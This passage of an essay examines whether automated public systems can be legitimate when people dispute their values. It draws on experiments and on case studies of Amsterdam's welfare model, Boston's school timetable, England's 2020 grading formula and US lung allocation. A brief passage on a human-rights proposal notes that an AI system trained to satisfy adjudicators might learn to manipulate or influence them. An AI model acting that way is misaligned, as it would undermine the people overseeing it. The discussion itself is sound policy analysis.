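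Procedure seems to help up to a point. In experiments on companies' algorithms, an appeal process made bad outcomes seem more legitimate. But when the algorithm relied on factors that participants considered arbitrary or morally dubious, such as race or the day of the week, neither an appeal nor a good outcome made up for it. This is some of the better evidence that people care about a system's values as well as whether they win. It also suggests that some values are so widely rejected that no procedure will make people accept them, though the weight a council gives to travel time is probably not one of these.

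Human involvement does not always make a decision more acceptable. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes an American experiment from 2018 in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair for tasks such as hiring, which they thought required intuition. In Hungary, survey participants generally trusted decisions with human involvement more than automated ones, but not for financial investments. In China, people who felt sure they posed no infection risk were more likely to call a quarantine decision reasonable if software had made it alone than if officials had taken part. Perhaps they suspected the officials of favouritism.

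Horvath, James and colleagues (2025) note that there has been little evidence for the common claim that human involvement makes AI in public services more acceptable, and they test that claim in Britain using visas and parking permits. The review also cites a 2022 finding that almost all data on how citizens perceive algorithmic fairness came from Western democracies. Governments outside the West should be cautious about assuming that putting an official in charge will reassure people.

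### From stated acceptance to compliance

People's survey answers about a speed limit may not match how they drive. Some drivers who call the limit illegitimate will obey it for fear of a fine, and some who approve of it will speed when they are late.

*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that measured behaviour, though it didn't involve AI. Participants earned money with a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30 per cent of their earnings as tax to one of ten organisations. Most participants were likely to approve of some of the organisations and not others. By default, the experimenters picked the recipient at random, but participants could pay for a system that gave them a say. The more influence a system gave them, the more they would pay for it, and the more honestly they paid their tax.

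This may be weaker evidence than it looks that a fair procedure makes people comply. Engel and his co-authors also asked participants which organisations they expected to be popular, and most expected, correctly, that others would choose organisations they themselves found acceptable. The researchers concluded that participants wanted a say mainly to direct the money where they wanted. If so, participants may comply less when they expect to lose the vote, which is the case that matters for contested values.

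Engel also cites research outside the laboratory, which finds instead that people obey the law mostly because of how they feel officials or courts have treated them or someone close to them. If so, a driver who rejects the council's weight may still keep to the limit if someone listened to her the last time she appealed. Automated regulators could make such treatment more common by answering every appeal promptly, or rarer by leaving nobody to appeal to.

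### What result would settle the question

A better test would separate three things that most of these experiments combine: whether a person shares the system's values, whether the decision benefits her, and whether she thinks the procedure was fair. A council could run one as follows:

1. Before anyone chooses a weight, ask each driver how many hours of travel she would give up to save a life.
2. Assign similar roads at random to one of two procedures. On some, residents vote on the weight after a public debate. On the others, an engineer picks it.
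3. Compare drivers who face the same speed limit, similar delays and the same number of fines, but who differ in whether they accept the weight.
4. Record what they say about the system, and also how fast they drive where they do not expect a camera.

*Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* uses part of this design. In one of its experiments, participants stated their views on LGBTQ+ rights and environmental protection. They also judged whether to uphold an investigation that a court or bank had opened after an AI system flagged a judge or loan manager for possible prejudice. They judged the fairness of using AI for this purpose separately from the fairness of its verdict. But participants were judging someone else's case and had nothing at stake.

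Here are two results the council might get on the roads where residents voted (the figures are invented):

| Result | Drivers who accept the weight and keep to the limit | Drivers who reject the weight and keep to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus unnecessary | 90% | 88% |
| Consensus indispensable | 90% | 45% |

The first result would show that people can reject a weight and still comply with it. The case would be stronger if the gap were much larger on the roads where an engineer chose, because the vote would probably explain the difference. The result would also need to last for years, and to hold when the losers are nearly half the town, since a small minority may comply only because everyone around them does.

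The second result alone would not show that consensus is necessary, because the council might have explained the weight badly or handled appeals rudely. The result would have to persist after the council had given good reasons, heard appeals fairly and held another vote. Compliance would also have to recover if, and only if, drivers came to accept the weight. If a better procedure closed the gap without changing anyone's mind about the weight, the gap would have been due to the original procedure.

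The answer may well differ by subject. Drivers might accept a weight they think is 100,000 hours too high, while believers might refuse any filter that blocks their scripture, however fair the vote. If so, the council's experience with roads would teach it little about censorship. The existing evidence fits this pattern, since an appeal helped with bad outcomes but not with decisions based on race. However, the experiments are too different to show which decisions people will accept despite disagreeing with them.

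The test also measures only sociological legitimacy, not the right to rule, and it works only where people can disobey. If the council installed speed limiters, it would have to look for other signs of rejection, such as complaints, tampering with the limiters, or votes for councillors who promise to remove them.

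## What happened to public systems whose values were disputed

Several governments have introduced, or nearly introduced, systems whose values people disputed. Amsterdam gave up a model that screened welfare applicants, Boston dropped a school timetable produced by an algorithm, and England abandoned a formula for exam grades four days after students saw the results. The United States still uses a formula to decide who is offered the next donated lungs, although people disagree about which factors should give a patient priority.

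All four systems are simpler than the AI that now drafts regulations, and they allocate burdens or benefits rather than write rules. But each was built to follow specified values, and officials had to decide whether to keep those values once people objected.

### Telling a disputed value from a mistake

Systems also fail for reasons that have little to do with values. If people would still object to a system that worked exactly as intended and broke no law, their objection is probably about values.

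Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, was meant to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It compared the earnings recipients had reported with their yearly income in tax records, and often spread that income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging makes her appear to have earned 500 dollars every fortnight, so the scheme would demand that she repay benefits for months in which she earned nothing. People disagree about how hard a government should pursue overpayments, but hardly anyone thinks it should collect debts that do not exist. The government later conceded in court that it had no legal basis for a debt calculated this way.

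The Dutch system SyRI is harder to classify. It combined records from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind it violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not fairly balance that aim against privacy, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. So SyRI ended because it was illegal, but the judges had to weigh fraud prevention against privacy to decide that. They could do this without a Dutch consensus about privacy because a human rights treaty already gave them the authority.

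Officials usually have several reasons for dropping a system. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned, and recorded every factor that contributed to each decision. The counts add up to 147, an average of more than two per system. The most common factor, in 31 cases, was an agency's doubt that the system did what it was supposed to do. Criticism or protest by civil society contributed in 26 cases, media investigations in 24, legal action in 19, and officials' own concerns about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination in 13.

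These categories do not show how many systems failed because of disputed values, since people can also protest against errors. The researchers also collected only cancelled systems, so their list does not show whether surviving systems faced less criticism. To find out, someone would have to study all contested systems, including those still running, but few governments keep the register this would require.

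### Amsterdam's welfare screening

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks doubtful enough to investigate. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over this initial screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, drawing on unusually full access to the model and its results.

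The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each application using 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. A flag did not take away anyone's benefits, but investigators could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

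Officials therefore had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical companion to the story, gives results for the original model on four measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
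| False discovery rate | Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three measures, while Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate. As with the parole board's software, equalising one measure generally leaves others unequal. City officials chose to equalise the false positive share. They reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear the same burden.

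This choice is easy to defend, but a different one would have been too. The figures imply that about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the others needed no investigation. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 13.7 per cent, non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their applications might still have thought the burden unequal, because they would have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for their Dutch counterparts.

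In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The data scientists retrained it, giving less weight to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had needed investigating and more weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had not. This removed most of the gap, but it widened the gap in the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. It also widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants that the city had not looked for.

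The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members that included welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so putting everyone's data through a model was disproportionate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a website with the city's account of the project, the Participation Council also considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk, and objected that the city used algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables but carried on. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

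The Participation Council's objection was partly about values, because even an accurate and unbiased Smart Check would have screened every applicant to catch a few. Officials may also find it hard to guess how recipients feel. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports a study in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions. A right of appeal raised trust only slightly.

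In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The journalists report that it flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at picking out the applications that needed attention. It also wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, which reversed the pattern in the first tests. The city, however, says that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the test for bias was inconclusive.

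"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias result. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. If it treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The model flagged too many people overall, probably because its threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

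In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The project's manager had wanted about one more year to improve it. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city had spent roughly 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

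The dispute about values came before the withdrawal but did not clearly cause it. Twenty months earlier, the Participation Council had told the city to stop, but the city stopped only when the model missed officials' own targets. If the pilot had gone well, Amsterdam might have kept the system even though representatives of the people it screened had rejected it.

### Boston's school start times

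In Boston the objection was more clearly about values, since nobody showed that the algorithm had failed to do what officials asked of it. Research suggests that teenagers do better if school starts later. Starting every school late would have been expensive, so officials planned to limit transport costs by starting younger children earlier. The district chose these aims, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had won a district competition wrote the algorithm that turned them into a timetable.

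In December 2017 the district published new start times for 105 of its 125 schools, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). Most high schools would start after 8:00, but some schools for younger children would start as early as 7:15. The Henderson School in Dorchester would start at 7:15 instead of 8:30 (WBUR, 2017).

Hundreds of parents packed a meeting to protest. School would start and finish earlier, so many of them would have to pay for more after-school childcare. Superintendent Tommy Chang said the district had aimed to make the most equitable decisions for the whole school system. The parents' group QUEST said on its website that the plan was racially inequitable and would probably do significant harm to families of colour. Because both sides appealed to equity, a survey would have found that Bostonians agreed school times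 should be equitable, but that agreement would not have helped the district set them.

About two weeks after the announcement, the district shelved the plan and kept the old start times. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) quotes Chang's letter to families, which said the changes had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended."

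The district had consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, partly through 17 community meetings. But The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) argues that the consultation never properly explained how the plan would change students' days, and that families had no chance to experiment with the model. People had discussed the objective without seeing what it would do to their own mornings, and by the time they could see this, the new times were only nine months away.

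Better consultation might have led to a better plan, but not one that everyone liked. In a survey of 76 parents at one large elementary school, described in slides from Boston Public Schools, every start time from 7:00 to 9:30 had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. Some parents presumably disliked the old times too, but families had already arranged their jobs and childcare around them. Some of the anger may have been about losing a familiar schedule at short notice, and a timetable drawn up by hand could have provoked that too.

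The district kept another algorithm by the same team, so it did not reject algorithms as such. This one assigned students to bus stops and buses to routes, and according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, it reduced the bus fleet by 7 per cent in the summer of 2017. Few people oppose using fewer buses for the same schools, whereas setting start times involved a trade-off between teenagers' sleep and other families' mornings.

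### England's exam grades in 2020

In England, the people affected by a grading system had agreed with its aims before it was used. When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams, including A-levels, which most university applicants in England take at 18. The education secretary told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to have grades awarded in a similar pattern to earlier years.

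Teachers estimated the grade each student would have got and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that the estimates were too high to use alone. They would have raised the share of A-level results at A*, the top grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent. Some schools also estimated more generously than others, which would have been unfair to students with strict teachers.

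Ofqual therefore looked for a formula to adjust the estimates. It tested 12 approaches, according to HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020), an article from a higher education think tank. Ofqual says it chose the one that predicted grades most accurately without systematically affecting particular groups, such as students of one sex or ethnicity. The formula predicted how many of each grade a school would get in a subject, based on the school's past results in that subject and that year's students' earlier exam results. The teachers' ranking then determined which student got which grade.

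Suppose the formula predicts two As for a chemistry class of 20, and the teachers have estimated five. The top two students in the ranking get an A, and the next three drop to a B. The student ranked third may well have deserved an A, but her grade depends on how well other students did at her school in previous years. If the same five students had been the whole class at a small school, they would all have kept their As, because Ofqual used teachers' estimates for very small groups, where the formula did not work.

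The formula lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.2 per cent, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Critics said it penalised able students at schools with poor past results, and the Royal Statistical Society complained about a lack of transparency. Ofqual had not published the full method in advance, partly because schools could then have worked out the grades themselves.

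Results came out on 13 August. On 17 August, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, apologised and withdrew the calculated grades. He said in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020) that the approach had "caused real anguish and damaged public confidence." Each student then received the higher of the teachers' estimate and the calculated grade.

Ofqual had consulted the public that spring, and in May it reported that 89 per cent of respondents agreed with its aims for the model (Ofqual, 2020). That exceeded the 85 per cent agreement Anthropic required from each group before including a line in its public constitution, but the model was still dropped. Respondents disagreed about appeals. Most teachers who responded accepted that students should have no way to challenge their teachers' judgement, while most students and parents wanted one. Ofqual decided not to allow such challenges.

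The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* reviewed the models used to calculate students' grades across the United Kingdom. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each used a different model, and the public rejected all four. The review found that tests of public acceptability had mostly asked people about the process of calculating grades rather than its effect on individuals. According to the review, a key cause of the rejection was the perception that the models disadvantaged poorer students, although the regulators' own analyses showed that gaps between groups had not widened.

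Comparing types of school gives a less reassuring picture, but it does not favour the replacement either:

| A-level grades at A or above | 2019 | Formula, 2020 | Final grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Difference in percentage points | 21.4 | 26.7 | 28.9 |

Independent schools gained from the formula partly because they had more small classes. Their lead over sixth-form colleges, which are mostly state-funded, grew further when teachers' grades replaced the formula. Withdrawing the formula removed the cases in which it had taken a grade away from a particular student, but independent schools kept their advantage.

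Much of the anger was probably about errors. Few people would have had much to complain about if the formula had given every student the grade she would have earned in an exam. But in its own tests, Ofqual counted a prediction as accurate if it was within one grade, and a student can lose a university place over one grade. Since no method could avoid errors, Ofqual had to make a value judgment about which kind to accept. Trusting teachers would inflate grades and favour schools that made optimistic predictions, while the formula would sometimes give too low a grade to an unusually good student at a weak school. Ministers reversed the result of Ofqual's choice as soon as they had to defend it to the students affected.

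### How the United States ranks lung patients

There aren't enough donated lungs for everyone who needs them, so someone has to rank the patients. People disagree about whether lungs should go to the sickest patients, to those likely to live longest after a transplant, to children, or to whoever is nearest the donor.

The United States has scored lung transplant candidates since 2005, but it used to rank them by distance first. A patient just over 250 nautical miles from the donor's hospital ranked behind patients within that distance, even if she was much sicker. Doctors challenged this because organs now survive longer journeys, and patients eventually challenged it in court, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Revising the US Lung Allocation System to Improve Patient Access to Transplant*. Under the old rules, patients with blood type O, short patients and patients whose antibodies reject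 many donors were also less likely to get a transplant.

In December 2018 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which makes the country's allocation rules, decided to replace such boundaries with a single score for each organ, as OPTN (2019) explains. Lungs came first. The score is a weighted sum:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>8</sub>*r*<sub>8</sub>

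Each *r* is the patient's rating on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is that attribute's weight. The weights add up to 100.

To find the weights, the network asked members of the transplant community to compare goals in pairs, such as urgency and survival after a transplant. OPTN (2020) reports one such exercise. A person who thinks urgency matters as much as survival and three times as much as distance implicitly weights them 3 to 3 to 1, or 43, 43 and 14 per cent. According to the transplant physician Valapour, several rounds of analysis suggested 15 per cent for biological disadvantages and 20 per cent for patient access, which covers children and people who once donated an organ. The lung committee wanted more evidence before it set the other weights.

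Researchers then simulated six sets of weights using patients on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. Simulated deaths on the list fell by 36 to 47 per cent, Physician's Weekly reports. They fell most when the score put more weight on survival while waiting and less on efficient placement, which covers distance and travel costs. The committee could use the simulations to compare the effects of each set of weights, but not to determine which set was right. It gave patient access 25 per cent of the total weight, more than the exercises had suggested.

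This example uses the weights in OPTN's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* to rank two invented patients. Anna is 15, fairly stable and far from the donor's hospital. Ben is 60, very ill and close by. They score the same on the remaining attributes, which are blood type, antibodies, height and past organ donation.

| Attribute | Weight | Anna's rating | Anna's points | Ben's rating | Ben's points |
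|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 23.6 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 21.2 |
| Survival after transplant | 23.6 | 0.8 | 18.9 | 0.6 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 | 18.9 | 1 | 18.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Efficient placement | 15.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Total | | | 46.4 | | 48.9 |

Ben gets the offer under the revised weights, which HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, sets out in its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. When the score came into use in March 2023, efficient placement had a weight of only 10, and the other three weights were 25, 25 and 20. Anna would then have had 48.5 points to Ben's 46.5 and would have got the offer. A shift of five points can decide who gets the lungs. Someone could reasonably object to that shift, because fewer patients died on the waiting list in the simulations when efficient placement counted for less.

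The magazine RT reports that, in early results, patients, especially the sickest, had a lower risk of dying or coming off the waiting list under the new score. Among the most urgent 5 per cent, the risk of death was about a third of what it had been under the rules before 2017. Better medical care over the same period may explain part of the improvement.

### Why the lung formula survived

It is tempting to credit the way the network chose the weights. It asked the people involved to compare the goals directly, simulated the results, published the numbers, and has already revised them. Boston and Ofqual had asked people mainly about aims or processes. But the four systems also differ in other ways that could explain the outcome:

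| | Amsterdam | Boston | England | US lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials could return to | Caseworkers | Old start times | Teachers' grades | Another way of ranking patients |
| Whether people could see what they had lost | Rarely | Yes, at once | Yes, at once | Rarely |
| Evidence that it worked | Disputed | Never used | Good overall, unreliable for individuals | Fewer deaths on the waiting list |

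Scarcity may matter more than anything the network did. Ofqual could give every student the higher of two grades without lowering anyone else's. There are too few donated lungs for every patient who needs one, so if the network withdrew its formula, it would have to rank patients in some other way, and people would dispute that ranking too.

The lung score also replaced an earlier score, so people compared it with another formula rather than with a teacher or caseworker they knew. Doctors had run such systems for years, and patients may trust doctors more than they trust a welfare office or a school district. The lung score is also a short list of published weights, so people can argue about whether efficient placement should count for 10 or 15. They could not have had that argument about a neural network.

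Or the losers may be less able to protest. Every family in Boston learned its new school start time on the same evening, and hundreds of parents could turn up at one meeting. Anna's family might never find out that she missed out on the lungs because one weight had changed. This cannot be the whole explanation, since welfare applicants in Amsterdam rarely knew what the model had done either, and the city withdrew it anyway. Still, the lung formula's continued use is weak evidence that people accept its values, because many of the patients it ranks too low will be too ill to protest, and some will die.

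These four cases were chosen because their outcomes are known, so they cannot show how often disputed values cause a system to fail, or which of these explanations is right, but they can refute a universal claim. The lung formula has lasted despite continuing disagreement about its weights, so a public system can keep running without moral consensus. Broad agreement on aims is also not enough to protect a system, since Ofqual's formula failed despite 89 per cent agreement with its aims.

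## Limited systems: shared prohibitions, advice and referral to people

The officials who run the lung formula have to put a number on every goal, because the lungs have to go to someone. Other regulators can choose how much to automate. A council that cannot agree on the value of a life could still use software to enforce the few rules that nearly everyone accepts. It could also have software recommend speed limits and leave the decision to a person, or let software set the limits on easy roads and refer the disputed ones to the council. Designers who choose these options hope to keep some of the benefits of automation without building in a disputed weight.

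### Human rights as limits

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) argue that binding international rules for AI need values that governments already endorse. They propose negative human rights, such as the rights to life and not to be tortured, which protect people from interference. They leave out positive rights, such as a right to education, because providing schools is a job for the state and not for every AI system.

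A right on paper is too vague for a machine to apply. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore define compliance by what an adjudicator would decide, so an action respects human rights if a particular system of courts or commissions would judge that it does. Their proposal works roughly as follows:

1. Governments agree on a convention that lists the protected rights.
2. Courts or specialised commissions decide cases under it, and their rulings count as the correct answers.
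3. Developers train a model to predict how likely a planned action is to violate a right, and how serious the violation would be.
4. The AI system drops any plan that is too risky, and weighs smaller risks against the plan's benefits.

The European Court of Human Rights alone has issued more than 60,000 judgments that could serve as training data. But the defendants in past cases were mainly people, governments and organisations, so Bajgar and Horenovsky expect private firms to supply most of the data, much as law firms now advise clients on how a court would rule.

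They also give a formula for the penalty. Suppose a system can earn at most 100 points for doing its job, and people will tolerate at most a one in 1,000 risk that a plan kills someone. The penalty for a death should then be 100 ÷ 0.001, or 100,000 points. A plan with a one in 500 risk costs 200 points on average, which is more than the system could ever earn, so it never chooses that plan. A plan with a one in 2,000 risk costs 50 points, and the system may choose it if it earns more than that. (The paper describes the 0.001 as the probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula makes sense only if it is the highest tolerable risk of violating it.)

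This threshold brings back the council's problem, because whoever sets the tolerable risk for the town's road is still trading lives against travel time. Hardly anyone rejects the right to life, but every speed limit above zero puts some lives at risk. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that the threshold cannot be zero and point out that Americans tolerate about 1.3 road deaths a year for every 10,000 registered vehicles.

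Shared prohibitions work better when following them means giving up little that anyone values. One good example is a monitor that stops a company's AI agents from breaking into other people's computers. But Bajgar and Horenovsky offer only limits on what a system may do, and say its goals must come from elsewhere. A regulator with only these limits could stop a power company from poisoning its neighbours, but it could not decide where to put five lawful power plants.

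A system trained to satisfy adjudicators may also learn to manipulate them, which Bajgar and Horenovsky call one of the main open challenges for their proposal. They suggest letting later adjudicators, with better tools, revise earlier rulings and increase the penalties, but admit that a system might try to influence those adjudicators too.

### When two rights conflict

Most human rights are not absolute, and they can conflict. Bajgar and Horenovsky give the example of free speech and privacy. They write that nobody can say in advance which should take priority, so an adjudicator has to weigh them in each case. They add that an AI system could learn to imitate this weighing.

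Suppose a resident posts a video of a named councillor leaving an addiction clinic, and an automated filter has to leave it up or take it down. In similar cases, courts have sided with privacy six times out of ten. The filter therefore predicts a 40 per cent chance that removing the video would violate free speech and a 60 per cent chance that leaving it up would violate privacy. Both risks are far too high to tolerate.

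Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that in uncertain cases a system could prefer the stricter reading of a right, do nothing where that is safe, or ask a person. Preferring the stricter reading does not settle this case, because a strict reading of free speech forbids removing the video and a strict reading of privacy forbids leaving it up. Doing nothing leaves the video up. One could argue that the resident who posted it, rather than the filter, is invading the councillor's privacy, but a filter that left the video up for that reason would be no use to her. The filter therefore has to ask a person.

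The six out of ten may also depend on which judges heard the cases. Bajgar and Horenovsky concede in a footnote that some issues may stay controversial and that decisions may depend partly on who sits on the court. On such issues, even a model that predicted every ruling perfectly would reproduce the views of a majority of judges rather than enforce what everyone accepts. People may still have good reason to accept a ruling because they accept the court's authority, but this is an argument from procedure, and Waldron would add that judges should not have the last word.

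### Agreement on cases without agreement on reasons

Bajgar and Horenovsky do not require governments to agree on why people have rights. They draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. In a single case, for example, three councillors could agree to cancel the father's fine for speeding to hospital with a sick child, without settling whose reason is right. One thinks that saving a life outweighs a speed limit, another that no parent should have to pay for acting out of desperation, and the third that the fine would deter nobody.

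A council can stop there, but a system that learns from the decision also has to apply it to new cases. Suppose the next driver was speeding to say goodbye to his dying mother. He wasn't saving a life, so the first councillor would fine him, while the other two might not. The councillors' agreement about the father doesn't settle whether the system should treat this driver the same way.

Agreement on outcomes is therefore a better basis for a system that applies decided cases to close matches than for one that generalises freely. As a check, designers could have the system work out a new case separately under each councillor's reasons, and refer it to the council unless the results agree.

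### Advice under the rules of administrative law

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for rules for advisory systems in American administrative law, which governs how agencies use the power that Congress gives them. An agency usually knows more about its subject than the legislators and judges who oversee it, and it may drift away from its purpose. Caputo expects the same two problems with AI systems that help to govern other AI systems. The rules he draws on could also apply to a system that advises the town on speed limits:

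| Rule for agencies | What it might mean for the town |
|---|---|
| Congress must give an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency | The council states the purpose of the limits before the system recommends any |
| Congress must be explicit when it delegates a major question | Permission to propose speed limits does not cover closing the town centre to cars |
| The agency must state its true reasons | Each recommendation comes with the forecast and weight behind it |
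| The public may comment before a rule takes effect | Residents see the proposed limit and get an answer to their objections |
| Some matters may be unsuitable for delegation | The council chooses the weight itself |

Such rules are attractive because people can enforce them without being experts. A judge who knows nothing about chemistry can still check whether an agency considered the evidence and explained its decision.

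The duty to give reasons is the hardest to carry over, because an agency has to give the reasons it actually acted on, not a plausible story made up afterwards. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to check an AI system's reasons better than anyone can check an official's, by examining the model's inner workings or monitoring the reasoning it writes out as it works. Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, on AI in national security, argues however that forcing the government to justify its choices becomes harder when it is hard to tell how its systems reached a decision. An agency can easily meet Caputo's rule if the recommendation comes from a published formula, but if it comes from a language model, meeting the rule depends on research that may not succeed.

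Caputo also leaves some doubt about which decisions people should make themselves. He suggests that thresholds for critical risks may be too important to leave to AI systems without significant human instruction and oversight. But in one example, an AI system proposes the thresholds at which companies must test their models thoroughly for danger, and an accountable person accepts or rejects them. This could be enough if the person really examines the proposal.

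### What people do with recommendations

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that people will oversee algorithms effectively. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents he surveyed, 20 restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches.

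Some people defer too much to an algorithm's advice, and others override good advice. In London, police using live face recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm did not reliably help people catch its mistakes, and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more.

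Where people disagree about values, the most worrying experiments Green cites are those on simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score led participants to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge deciding on bail has to balance the risk that a defendant will reoffend against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. If a score makes her give more weight to the risk, it changes that balance without anyone having voted for the change, even though she still makes the decision herself.

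Newer studies of real decisions find much less deference. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts. In the first randomised trial in a real court, with a sample of 1,891, judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, though some would presumably have made the same decision anyway. Their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from the control group's. Another study found that the influence of recommendations declined over time. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in admissions to a selective American college, with a sample of 19,545. Showing staff a more or less favourable prediction for the same applicant made little difference to their decisions.

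These results are evidence against the claim that experts generally defer to algorithms. They are weaker evidence about other settings, because good studies cover few tools and nearly all come from the United States. In one other setting, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The court tools also produce simple scores, whereas a language model can write a persuasive argument for its recommendation.

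Whether overriding an algorithm helps depends on who does it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out relevant details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges tended to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

Better predictions would not remove the difficulty for an agency whose values people dispute. The weights in the software decide the case if officials defer to it, while the result depends partly on which official gets the case if they override it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that strict and lenient judges differ partly in which mistake they would rather make, jailing someone harmless or releasing someone dangerous. Either way, the decision may rest on weights that nobody with the authority to set them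 has chosen.

An agency can reduce the problem by having officials record a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion, which has improved results in some experiments that Green cites. It can also show them the results of several weights instead of recommending one option. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it does not damage their careers. But Green doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem. Governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials do, and then ask the same officials to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

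### Approval by a legislature

Green would have people make the main decision earlier, before an agency uses an algorithm in important decisions. The agency would have to publish a justification, with evidence that its staff can supervise the algorithm in practice, and get it approved by the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the city council's approval. Green also thinks governments may be able to use machine learning for pure predictions, but should not use it where an official has to balance a prediction against other considerations.

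In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes a stricter version for the US government. Congress would ban AI by default from a list of "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic military operations. To use a system in one of these cases, the president would send Congress a detailed description of it, with test results and safeguards. Congress could then approve that system by an ordinary law, possibly with an expiry date. Narrow tools and testing would be exempt.

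O'Keefe gives two main reasons. First, soldiers and civil servants can refuse an unlawful order, but a government could build AI systems that always obey. Second, Congress cannot foresee every choice such a system will face, but it can question the designers of a particular system, much as the Senate questions a nominee for high office.

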